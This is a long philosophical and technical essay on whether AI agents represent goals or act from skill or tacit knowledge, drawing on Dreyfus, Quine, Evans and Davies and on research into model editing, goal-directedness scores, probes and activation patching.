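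Such machines keep no map, because they can look at the world again whenever they need to. They depend on cues that are easy to detect. In Kirsh's example, a robot finds doors by looking for a top right and a bottom left corner in a suitable arrangement. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the kind of door doesn't change.

In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) applied similar ideas to a video game called Pengo. As Spector describes the game in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. Agre and Chapman accept that people make plans, but they think moment-to-moment improvisation is more basic. Their program, Pengi, plays in a way that looks planned, but it uses no explicit model of the world.

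Pengi represents things by their relation to the penguin and their role in what it is doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Researchers call this deictic representation. A conventional planning program would instead label every bee, record its position and search through sequences of moves. Pengi doesn't need to tell the bees apart, because the same response works for whichever one is chasing the penguin. Its controller works much like an electronic circuit that takes the current facts about these roles as input and outputs the next action. For example, if the bee chasing the penguin is behind a block, the circuit can make the penguin kick the block.

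Pengi has representations, since "the bee that is chasing me" stands for something, but it has no model of the maze and no plan. It therefore shows better than the soap bubble what the skill view can claim about artificial agents. The folder agent could register a file as "the only copy of what I am about to delete" and stop, without any internal state that represents the outcome it protects by stopping.

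In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman says that several researchers realised independently in 1985 that activity doesn't require plans. He was answering the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who had criticised "universal plans" and extended the criticism to Pengi. A universal plan fixes a response to every possible situation in advance. Such schemes could become too large, because the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of things in them. Describing things by role reduces the number of situations, since swapping two bees doesn't create a new one. This helps less when the correct response depends on facts outside the present scene.

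### Tasks that the present situation does not settle

Kirsh thinks that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts, and he uses jigsaw puzzles to explain why. A piece either fits a gap or it doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. Kirsh calls such behaviour situation-determined. It succeeds only if the agent can perceive enough cues and the actions they prompt have no irreversibly bad effects later. Kirsh disputes Brooks's view, which he summarises as the claim that 97% of human activity is situation-determined.

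Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that go beyond these limits:

- activities that depend on predicting what other agents will do
- responses to events out of the agent's sight or in the future
- activities that require an objective view of the situation, such as following a recipe or taking advice
- problem solving, such as rearranging a full refrigerator to fit in a new pot
- creative activities, such as much of our use of language

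The folder task goes beyond them in several ways. A deletion can be irreversible, the auditors will need the invoices later, and whether to message a colleague depends on how she is likely to react. The important properties may also be invisible. Kirsh describes a child who doesn't hit a dog because she knows it would hurt the dog, although she cannot see the dog's capacity to be hurt. He explains this by her concepts. To have a concept, in his sense, is to recognise what several things have in common and to be able to combine this with other concepts, including in thoughts about what might happen. A child who knows that dogs are alive and that living things can feel pain can infer that hitting a dog would hurt it.

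Advice raises a similar problem. If someone hears that a friend has broken his legs, she expects to see a person on crutches and can recognise him from a distance. The auditors' note should similarly change how the folder agent treats old invoices, but a machine tuned to one visual cue cannot use such information. Kirsh makes the same complaint about a robot hand that finds cola cans by a red streak and a shiny surface, because nothing it has learned will help it pick up a coffee cup.

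These objections apply more strongly to Brooks's hand-wired machines than to trained networks. A network can learn features that cans and cups share, and a language model routinely takes sentences as input. A defender of the skill view can treat the auditors' note as part of the situation, to which the agent responds as directly as the driver responds to the ramp. Kirsh allows for this when he says that a system might have concepts without containing anything that looks like a symbol. But the system must be able to recombine what it has learned, and whether a given network can do so is an empirical question.

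In an argument directly about goals, Kirsh imagines a household robot that opens the refrigerator and chooses according to its strongest current want. This is adequate for hunger and thirst, but not when the robot must weigh taste, diet and appearance, or turn down a dull breakfast now for a good lunch later. Kirsh argues that without representation, desires are not modular enough to reason about or to combine in new ways. Abel and Ho make the same point with their example of the rat and its cheeses, and a defender of the view that skill needs no represented goal can again reply only that training covered the combinations that matter.

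### Representations in reinforcement learning

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reply to a more recent view related to Dreyfus's. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that a person can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues answer that Hutto and Myin recognise only representations that describe how the world is. Reinforcement learning, which scientists use to model how brains control action, relies on another kind, which helps an agent find opportunities for successful action and is judged by reward rather than accuracy.

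One of them is the value $V(s)$ of a state $s$, which estimates the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Another is the forward model $M'$, which predicts what an action will lead to. An agent that has both can choose the action with the best expected result:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a, M')\, V(s')$$

For each action $a$ available in the current state $s_t$, the sum weights the value of every possible next state $s'$ by its predicted probability. Suppose grabbing at the leaf now has a 30% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth 0, while stepping forward always leads to a state worth 5. Grabbing has an expected value of 3, so the agent steps forward. It can make this comparison even for an action it has never tried. No present stimulus triggers such a prediction, because the predicted state does not exist yet.

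Dreyfus uses reinforcement learning to argue that skill needs no represented goal. He cites a 1998 paper by Eiji Mizutani and Stuart Dreyfus on actor-critic networks, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates value. He says the simulated learner develops the equivalent of a sense of how it is doing "without needing to represent the goal". Rusanen and colleagues, by contrast, count such value estimates as representing goals.

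Dreyfus has the better case about value on its own, because a value is a single number, and the same number could go with a caught leaf or a tidy folder. Similarly, a searcher who hears "hot" or "cold" learns how well she is doing but not what she is looking for. An agent that also has a forward model has internal states that stand for possible outcomes, and it selects actions by comparing them. The reply from Rusanen and colleagues is therefore strongest for agents that plan with a learned model and weakest for agents trained by the simplest policy-gradient method, which run without a value estimate or a forward model.

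A defender can also point out that an observer's description of an agent need not correspond to anything inside it. The statement that the agent protects files without backups might only summarise a thousand separate responses, and the network might no more contain that rule than a soap film contains a representation of a sphere. Rusanen and colleagues partly support this caution. They stress that "agent" and "environment" are technical terms in reinforcement learning, and that a forward model represents the algorithm's own synthetic environment, not the physical world. They also quote researchers whose system learns internal states that need not match the true state of its surroundings. Failing to find the observer's categories in such a system would not show that it represents nothing. The distinction between description and mechanism is therefore a reason not to reject the skill view hastily,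 but it is not evidence that any particular network works without a represented goal.

### What the view predicts about a network

If the skill view is right about the folder agent, researchers may find a lot of information about the present situation in its activations. As in Pengi, much of it should concern how things relate to the agent, such as the fact that the file it is about to delete has no other copy. Researchers may also find a signal for whether things are going well or badly. They should not find a state that represents the finished outcome and steers the agent towards it from many different situations.

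If the skill view is right, the agent has nothing like the thermostat's dial, so researchers shouldn't be able to change what it aims at while leaving its grasp of the situation intact. Altering the signal that things are going well might make the agent persist longer or give up sooner, but wouldn't redirect it to a new outcome of their choosing. Its response to the auditors' note should depend on how closely the note resembles something in its training. If researchers could swap one internal state for another and the agent then took suitable steps towards a different outcome in unfamiliar conditions, the skill view would be wrong about that agent.

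Dreyfus exempts deliberate action from his view, which complicates the test. He could accept that an agent represents a goal when it stops to reason about an unfamiliar request, and still deny that the same agent represents one when it clears its hundredth folder. To keep the view testable, its defenders have to say before the experiment which tasks count as routine for the agent.

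## The view that agents have tacit knowledge

A description such as "the agent protects files without backups" may only summarize a set of responses, or it may describe something inside the agent that produces all of them. Supporters of the tacit knowledge view believe that agents sometimes contain such a thing, so they need a way to tell the two cases apart. Philosophers worked on this problem decades before language models existed, when they debated whether people know the grammar of their own language.

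### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the rules of their grammar even though they can't state them. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what this could mean. He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at two Danish schools learn English, each school using a different system, and they end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's English, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. In Quine's sense, a rule guides someone only if he knows it, can state it and acts as he does because of it. Native speakers learned neither system, yet on Chomsky's view they could still know one and not the other.

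Quine accepts that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, since they haven't learned each sentence separately. He objects to the claim that they unconsciously prefer one of two grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help, because nobody has explained what would make a division right. Quine doesn't rule out an answer, but he insists that it must connect to something observable besides the sentences people accept, such as the inferences they are ready to make.

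Moving the coin was enough to distinguish between two descriptions of the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but no new sentence can distinguish between Quine's two grammars, because they agree on every possible sentence.

In 1968, the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed one solution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* calls the optimal simulation argument. If the best machine simulation of a behaviour works by following certain instructions, then people who behave in the same way tacitly know those instructions. Fodor assumes that like effects have like causes. The Danish schoolboys are a counterexample, because they sound alike for different reasons. Similarly, an agent may clear a folder just as a careful employee would without having the employee's knowledge.

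Philosophers and linguists still disagree about whether Chomsky met the challenge. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says the general consensus is that he did, but argues that Chomsky's replies were inadequate.

### Evidence from learning, loss and revision

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, proposed in 1981 that rival theories of what a speaker knows differ in the causes they attribute to her behaviour. His example is a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the debate, compares three theories of what someone who understands this language knows:

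- The list theory gives the meaning of each of the 100 sentences separately.
- The combining theory has ten entries for names, ten for predicates and one rule for putting them together.
- The built-in theory has the same ten entries for names, but includes the combining rule in each of the ten entries for predicates.

All three assign the same meanings to the same sentences. Evans suggests that someone who tacitly knows a theory has one disposition for each expression that the theory treats separately. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains that the form of the correct theory then depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions. Evidence about that structure comes from how people gain and lose the ability to understand the sentences. If an injury leaves a speaker unable to understand any of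 the ten sentences about John but doesn't affect the other 90, a single state was probably responsible for her understanding of all ten. A speaker who had memorised the list could lose her understanding of any one sentence without losing the others.

Martin Davies, who developed this approach, found a gap in it. He imagines a speaker who has stored the list in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two types of nutrient keep alive. When the supply of a nutrient fails, she loses every sentence with a certain name or predicate, as if she had lost an entry in the combining theory. But the supply is unrelated to what the cells contain. Davies therefore also asks what happens when the speaker revises what she knows. If she finds out that a name refers to Harry, not John, a single change should correct all ten sentences that contain it. Revision can also distinguish the combining theory from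 the built-in theory, because revising the combining rule takes one change in the first theory and ten in the second.

The same gap affects experiments on neural networks. If researchers switch off part of the folder agent and the agent starts deleting irreplaceable files of every kind, that part may only have helped it read directory listings. The evidence is better if altering the part shifts the agent's behaviour to a new, consistent pattern in all the relevant cases. This still isn't proof because, as *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* points out, someone might invent a counterpart of the nutrient story for this kind of revision too.

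### Davies's three conditions

In 1990, Davies set three conditions for saying that a network tacitly knows a rule. His sense of "tacit" is narrower than that of Michael Polanyi, whose theme was that people know more than they can tell. Budding explains the conditions by imagining a network that adds "Paris" or "Berlin" to the end of unfinished sentences about landmarks, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".

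Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something. The landmark network's do, because they are words. Describing them by their meaning also shows that many differently worded prompts depend on the same fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

Causal systematicity requires the processing inside the network to mirror such a pattern. A single mechanism must help produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and a different one must help produce "Berlin" for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies calls such a mechanism a causal common factor.

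Syntactic structure requires the network's internal patterns for all the Eiffel Tower prompts to share a physical property that triggers the same mechanism, even if the patterns differ in other ways. "Syntactic" here refers to this shared property, not to grammar.

A network could give all the right answers and still fail the condition of causal systematicity. If it had memorised the answer to each prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a separate process would lead from each prompt to "Paris". An intervention would distinguish this network from one with a causal common factor, even if both gave the same answers. Changing the process for one prompt so that the network answers "Rome" would leave its other answers unchanged. In a network with a common factor, one change would make it answer every prompt about the Eiffel Tower as if the tower were in Rome, while it would still place the Brandenburg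 Gate in Berlin.

This answers Quine's demand for evidence, at least for networks. He looked for it in what speakers are disposed to do and say, whereas researchers can inspect a network's internals, change one part and observe the effect.

Whether a network is causally systematic depends on the pattern in question. A network might have a separate mechanism for each landmark, or a single mechanism that maps everything French to Paris. It would be causally systematic in both cases, but with respect to different patterns.

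Davies also doesn't require the common factor to have a meaning that anyone could state, so the tacit knowledge view is compatible with much of the skill view. Pengi's circuit responds the same way to whichever bee is chasing the penguin, so it has something like a common factor for being chased, without representing any outcome. However, the tacit knowledge view does rule out an agent whose responses to related cases are all separate.

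### The coffee objection

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations can have tacit knowledge. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the surrounding words. The pattern for "coffee" therefore differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes both, and the network does not meet the condition of syntactic structure.

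Taken strictly, this objection puts a network that handles hundreds of new phrases about coffee in the same class as a table with one entry per phrase. That seems too harsh, and Budding proposes a weaker condition for language models. These models are transformers, networks that first convert each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Budding argues that this similarity is enough, because it lets the network recognise similar inputs and process them by a shared mechanism even when they have no identical property.

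Nearness in the embedding space is less useful than this suggests. In a typical transformer, the first embedding of "coffee" is the same in both phrases, apart from any information about its position. The patterns diverge only in later layers, as the network mixes in the context. So for a repeated word, the network already meets Davies's original condition at the embedding layer. The condition is harder to meet when the inputs share no important words. "The iron tower beside the Seine" refers to the same landmark as "the Eiffel Tower", but the network can identify it only by combining the words in later layers.

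The distance between embeddings also doesn't always match the distinctions that matter for a task. "Signed" and "unsigned" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may well be close together, but the folder agent should treat a signed contract differently from an unsigned draft. Conversely, "an unmerged branch of code" and "the last copy of a photograph" are dissimilar phrases, but the same constraint protects both things they describe.

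Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm whether similar inputs take identical pathways through a network, and she relies on editing experiments for indirect evidence. Nearness therefore can't explain why one mechanism handles all the cases, as Davies wanted syntactic structure to do. It would be better to keep his condition but let the shared property arise inside the network. Different inputs could lead to a common state in a middle layer, and later processing could depend on that state. Distributed representations allow this, but only experiments can establish whether a particular network works this way.

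### What the fact-editing experiments showed

Budding's main evidence comes from a study of early language models by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began with a method called causal tracing. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the middle layers were important, specifically those in components called MLP modules, which transform each word's activations separately.

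To test whether these modules store facts, they edited them with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key is the activation pattern for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a pattern that carries information about that subject. To move the tower to Rome, the method finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the matrix so that the tower's key $k_*$ produces it. The edit has the form

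$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,u^{\top}, \qquad u^{\top} k_* = 1$$

For the key $k_*$, the new matrix gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $u^{\top} k$ times the change at $k_*$. The method chooses $u$ to disturb the values of other stored keys as little as possible. A differently worded prompt about the tower receives nearly the whole edit if its key is close to $k_*$, because $u^{\top} k$ is then close to 1. Nearness therefore matters among keys in a middle layer, not among the embeddings at the start.

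The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. After one edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, a model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. Budding concludes that the edited modules work as causal common factors, and that some language models may therefore have tacit knowledge. She calls the evidence preliminary because the edits sometimes failed to carry over and sometimes changed unrelated facts. The results are also several years old and come from much weaker models than current agents use.

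Meng and colleagues reported that their edits work in only one direction, which narrows Budding's conclusion. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. These models therefore had at most one common factor for prompts that start from the landmark and another for prompts that start from the city, with no single factor for the whole fact. Davies's conditions allow tacit knowledge of such one-way associations, but someone who knows where the Space Needle is can normally use the fact in both directions.

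Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They found that where causal tracing locates a fact doesn't predict where editing works. According to Budding, edits at other locations were about as effective as the original ones. Hase and colleagues also point out that a successful edit doesn't show that editing that component was necessary or the best choice. Partly because of Hase and colleagues' finding, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to three kinds of weight matrix across the layers of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

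Budding suggests that several layers may do similar work, so a common factor could extend over all of them. This is possible, but the edit may instead have added a new mechanism that overrides the old one. If someone puts up a road sign and every driver follows it to Rome, this shows that all the drivers pass that spot, but it doesn't prove that an earlier sign there sent them to Paris.

Similarly, if an edit also changes answers to paraphrases but not answers about other landmarks, this shows that prompts about the Eiffel Tower produce similar states at the edited layer, and that these states differ from those for other landmarks. This is better evidence for syntactic structure, where the shared property is inside the network, than for causal systematicity. Even that evidence is modest when the paraphrases all contain the words "Eiffel Tower", because similar states are then unsurprising.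 The objection doesn't refute Budding's claim that language models can meet Davies's conditions, but the edits don't establish that Meng and colleagues found the mechanism that produced the original answers.

### From facts to constraints and purposes

Davies's conditions can also apply to an agent's task. The folder agent would tacitly know that it must not destroy anything irrecoverable if a single mechanism made it careful with unmerged code, files without backups and the last copies of photographs. Three unconnected habits could produce the same behaviour without the agent having this knowledge.

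A constraint is harder to find than a fact because it has no single output. The common factor for the Eiffel Tower always leads to "Paris", whereas the constraint might lead the agent to keep the file, copy the code to a server or ask a colleague about the photograph. Researchers would have to look for a change that made the agent careless in all three cases but didn't affect how it handled easily replaced files.

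Further training could provide the kind of evidence that Evans and Davies sought in learning and revision. Suppose the team installs a storage system that keeps deleted documents for a year, and retrains the agent to stop hesitating before it deletes documents. If the agent's habits are separate, it should remain as careful with code as before, but if one mechanism produces them all, it may become careless with code too, even though the new system doesn't cover code. Tacit knowledge of a constraint would thus make an agent's caution more general, but one badly chosen round of training could also remove more of it.

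A purpose can be tacit in the same way. Suppose the team wants free space so it can keep working. A single mechanism might lead the agent to compress old logs, move large recordings to cheaper storage and leave the current project alone. The agent would then know the purpose tacitly, even if none of its internal states represented the team being able to work.

Finding a common factor doesn't settle how to describe what the agent knows. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Wright's complaint that matching a speaker's causal structure may reveal only a sensitivity to the form of expressions, not to their meaning. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if it has to deliver the right meanings. The folder agent's mechanism might likewise respond to whether a file appears only once in the directory listing, not to whether anyone could recover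 it. A file that appears only once is usually but not always unrecoverable, so researchers could test the mechanism on a file that is listed once but has a second copy on a disk in a drawer. Even after an intervention has shown that there is one mechanism, they need new test cases like this to establish what it responds to.

### How a tacit constraint differs from a goal

Evans thought that tacit knowledge of grammar differs from ordinary belief because it serves only speaking and understanding, whereas a belief must be able to serve many projects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse to eat it, keep her friends away from it or serve it to her enemies. If she thinks that small doses would make her immune, she may take a spoonful every day. A rat that has learned to avoid the soup can use what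 it has learned only to avoid it.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes from this isolation that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge, since it has no connection to the speaker's reasons or concepts. Budding leaves that question aside and considers only what tacit knowledge can explain about behaviour. This is reasonable for artificial agents, because the difference between Susie and the rat matters whether or not we call the rat's state knowledge.

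For example, suppose the company has to erase a former customer's records so that nobody can recover them. An agent that represents this outcome and knows which files have backups can use that knowledge to find and delete the backups too. An agent whose sensitivity to backups serves only a tacit constraint against permanent loss is like the rat. It may readily delete the duplicates but hesitate to delete the last copy, even though the task requires deleting every copy.

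The two agents should also respond differently to interventions. Replacing a separable goal should make the agent pursue the new one, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains. Altering the mechanism behind a tacit constraint would only change how strongly a missing backup deters the agent from acting.

Real networks may fall between these extremes. The edited model that placed the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the Eiffel Tower used its new association for more than naming a city, so that association was less isolated than Evans's rules of grammar. A single agent may also combine both kinds of structure. It could represent the goal of freeing 50 gigabytes while a tacit constraint accounts for its care with contracts. Replacing the goal would then leave that care intact.

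## Tests that can tell the three views apart

The simplest tests change one feature of a task and check whether the agent adapts. For the folder agent, researchers could change the goal (make room on a different drive), the layout (the same files in different subfolders) or the value of an outcome, as the auditors' note does. The goal view predicts that the agent can cope with all of these changes without further training, while the skill view predicts that it can cope only with changes that resemble its training. If the agent has tacit knowledge of a constraint, then after a change it should still be careful with all the kinds of file the constraint covers, or with none of them.

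One kind of test changes a task's layout without changing its difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way to a goal square in a maze drawn with text characters. They reflected the mazes, rotated them, exchanged rows for columns, or swapped the start with the goal. The shortest route stayed the same length, but an agent that had only learned to head for one corner would do worse on some versions. The model did about equally well on all of them. However, when the researchers removed the door that a key opened, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It may have had a learned response to keys or a second goal of collecting them, and either would produce the same detours.

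### Scores for goal-directedness

Failures are also hard to interpret, because an agent may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it. Researchers have proposed scores that allow for this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that people may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict it. The paper compares two predictions of an agent's choices, one assuming that the agent chooses at random and the other that it is trying to maximise a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome.

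An agent can pursue a goal clumsily, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that an agent could reach. For each level they take the policy that reaches it but is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids building in further assumptions about the agent. These policies form the set $\Pi_U$. The score of an agent with policy $\pi$, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

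$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, where $o_D$ is what the agent has observed before $D$ and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first term measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a random guess does.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess gets $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids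 the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with ability more directly. They estimate how well an agent could do if it used all its relevant capabilities $c$, and compare this with how well it does:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_c - r_0}$$

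Here $r$ is the agent's expected total reward on the task, $r_0$ is its expected reward if it chose at random, and $r_c$ is the highest expected reward of any policy with the agent's capabilities. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate heights and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17 cm and the model's 16.5 cm, the model scores $(16.5 - 15)/(17 - 15) = 0.75$. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

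This comparison works well for unstated requirements. Suppose the folder agent finds every backup when asked only to do that, but doesn't look for backups when it clears a folder. Inability doesn't explain the omission, but another aim might. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they note that developers may also have trained the model to keep its outputs short.

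Both scores are calculated from an agent's behaviour alone, so a network that has memorised every move gets the same score as one that works out its route and makes the same moves. The scores also depend on what the researchers choose to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. In the CoinRun training levels, the goal of reaching the coin would predict the agent's behaviour as well as the goal of reaching the end.

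### What behaviour leaves open

Watching an agent longer doesn't always help. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows what an agent is trying to maximise and has seen everything it does in one environment. They assume that the agent's behaviour fits some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in that environment.

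In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system could have either of two internal models, which match on everything an observer can see. In both, the first treatment works for 60% of patients and the second for 40%, so the system chooses the first. Now suppose all the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. One model then predicts success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. The system's next choice depends on which model it has, and an observer can't tell which from its past behaviour.

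Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a decision by the agent, especially if the new condition was already common in the old environment, and that observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Prediction is also harder when the agent's goal is unknown, because the agent may have learned to maximise something that merely accompanied the intended quantity during training.

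Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that searches for cheese can't be told apart from one that wanders, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero. That score is sensible if it measures evidence, but it doesn't show that a goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the goal would be. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, cheese right now or an end to its hunger. With two mice, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

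Some researchers doubt that looking inside an agent would help identify its goals. Two systems might implement the same goal in completely different ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate the first problem, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted data points and had no outcome to pursue over several steps. The classifiers also received raw weights, whereas researchers searching for goals usually examine activations.

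Rajcic and Søgaard's point about exactness is stronger, because no finite set of tests will establish every detail of what a mouse wants. Researchers can still compare two candidate goals by finding a case where the goals differ, such as a yellow sponge. They can also study how one network realises a goal, even if other networks realise it differently.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice learned to track their progress through a task, and conclude that the mice did not need to represent the goal itself. Dreyfus's account of skill predicts this kind of progress tracking. Evidence that an agent tracks how close it is to finishing therefore fits both the goal view and the skill view.

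### Reading activations with probes

Researchers usually begin studying a network's internals with a probe. To test whether the folder agent registers that a file has a backup, they run the agent on many folders and record its activations at one layer. They label each recording "backup" or "no backup", train a small classifier on most of the recordings, and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about backups in a form it can extract.

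The result doesn't show that the agent uses this information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes how researchers using probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. It warns that researchers must still consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

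The result also doesn't show that the network inferred the information. The file names might already reveal it, so the first control is to check whether a probe trained on the raw directory listing does just as well. Researchers can also probe a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

A powerful probe may also learn the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from a language model's activations. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could only memorise them. A simple linear probe identified 97.2% of the real parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels. A larger probe, with a hidden layer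 of 1,000 units, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%, but accuracy on the random labels fell to 80.6%. Varying a probe's size is an easy way to check any probing result.

The random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but always has the same label in the control task. The control therefore measures memorisation, not whether a probe could infer grammar from context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest code for the labels that the probe can provide, given the activations. This measure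 was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not. Even a perfect probe, however, would not show whether the agent uses the information the probe finds.

### Changing activations

Researchers can answer that question only by changing something inside the network. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. Suppose two folders are identical, except that a file has a backup in folder B and none in folder A. The agent keeps the file in A and deletes it in B. The researchers record the activations $h_A$ at one place in the network during the first run, start the second run, and overwrite the activations there:

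$$h_B \leftarrow h_A$$

If the agent now keeps the file in B, the copied activations contain information about a difference between the two folders that affects its decision. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing uses the same principle.

A successful patch doesn't show what that difference is. Perhaps the listing for A was shorter, and the agent responded to its length. Researchers can check this by copying from a third folder that has a short listing and a backup. If length isn't the cause, the agent should still delete the file. A patch close to the output may also copy only the decision to keep the file. To test for a goal, researchers should therefore copy from a run with a different goal into a situation where that goal requires steps the agent took in neither original run. If the agent then takes those steps, the patch has transferred more than an action.

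Another method, often called steering, adds a direction to the activations. Researchers average the activations from many runs in which the agent was careful, subtract the average from careless runs, and add a multiple of the difference $v$ during a new run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If a positive $\alpha$ makes the agent more careful and a negative $\alpha$ makes it less careful, then moving along this direction is enough to change its behaviour. However, the agent may not use the direction in ordinary runs. A large $\alpha$ can also damage the network, and a damaged agent may look careful only because it has stopped deleting anything. The appropriate control is a random direction of the same length, which should not have the same effect.

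To ablate a component, researchers set its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, or remove only the part along a direction they have found. If the agent then deletes irreplaceable files, its caution depended on what they removed. But the agent may have lost the ability to read the listing, as in Davies's story of the nutrients, so researchers need to check that it can still do unrelated tasks with the same files. They should also ablate other components of similar size. If an ablation has no effect, the component may still matter, because other components may do the same work.

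All three interventions can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works. Researchers should record activations from many ordinary runs and check how far the altered ones lie from them, both where they made the change and in later layers. They should check the activations in combination, because values that are each common can be rare together. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are both common among adults, but hardly anyone has both. Replacing activations with their average usually keeps the network closer to its normal states than setting them to zero does, although the average may also be a state that the network never enters.

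### When information counts as a representation

Researchers disagree about which of these results show that a network represents something. The most permissive standard, that a network represents whatever someone can read from its activations, is too broad. Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. By this standard, a network that only copied a directory listing would represent everything anyone could work out from the listing. Allowing only simple probes gives a more sensible answer, but the answer then depends on the observer's choice of probe.

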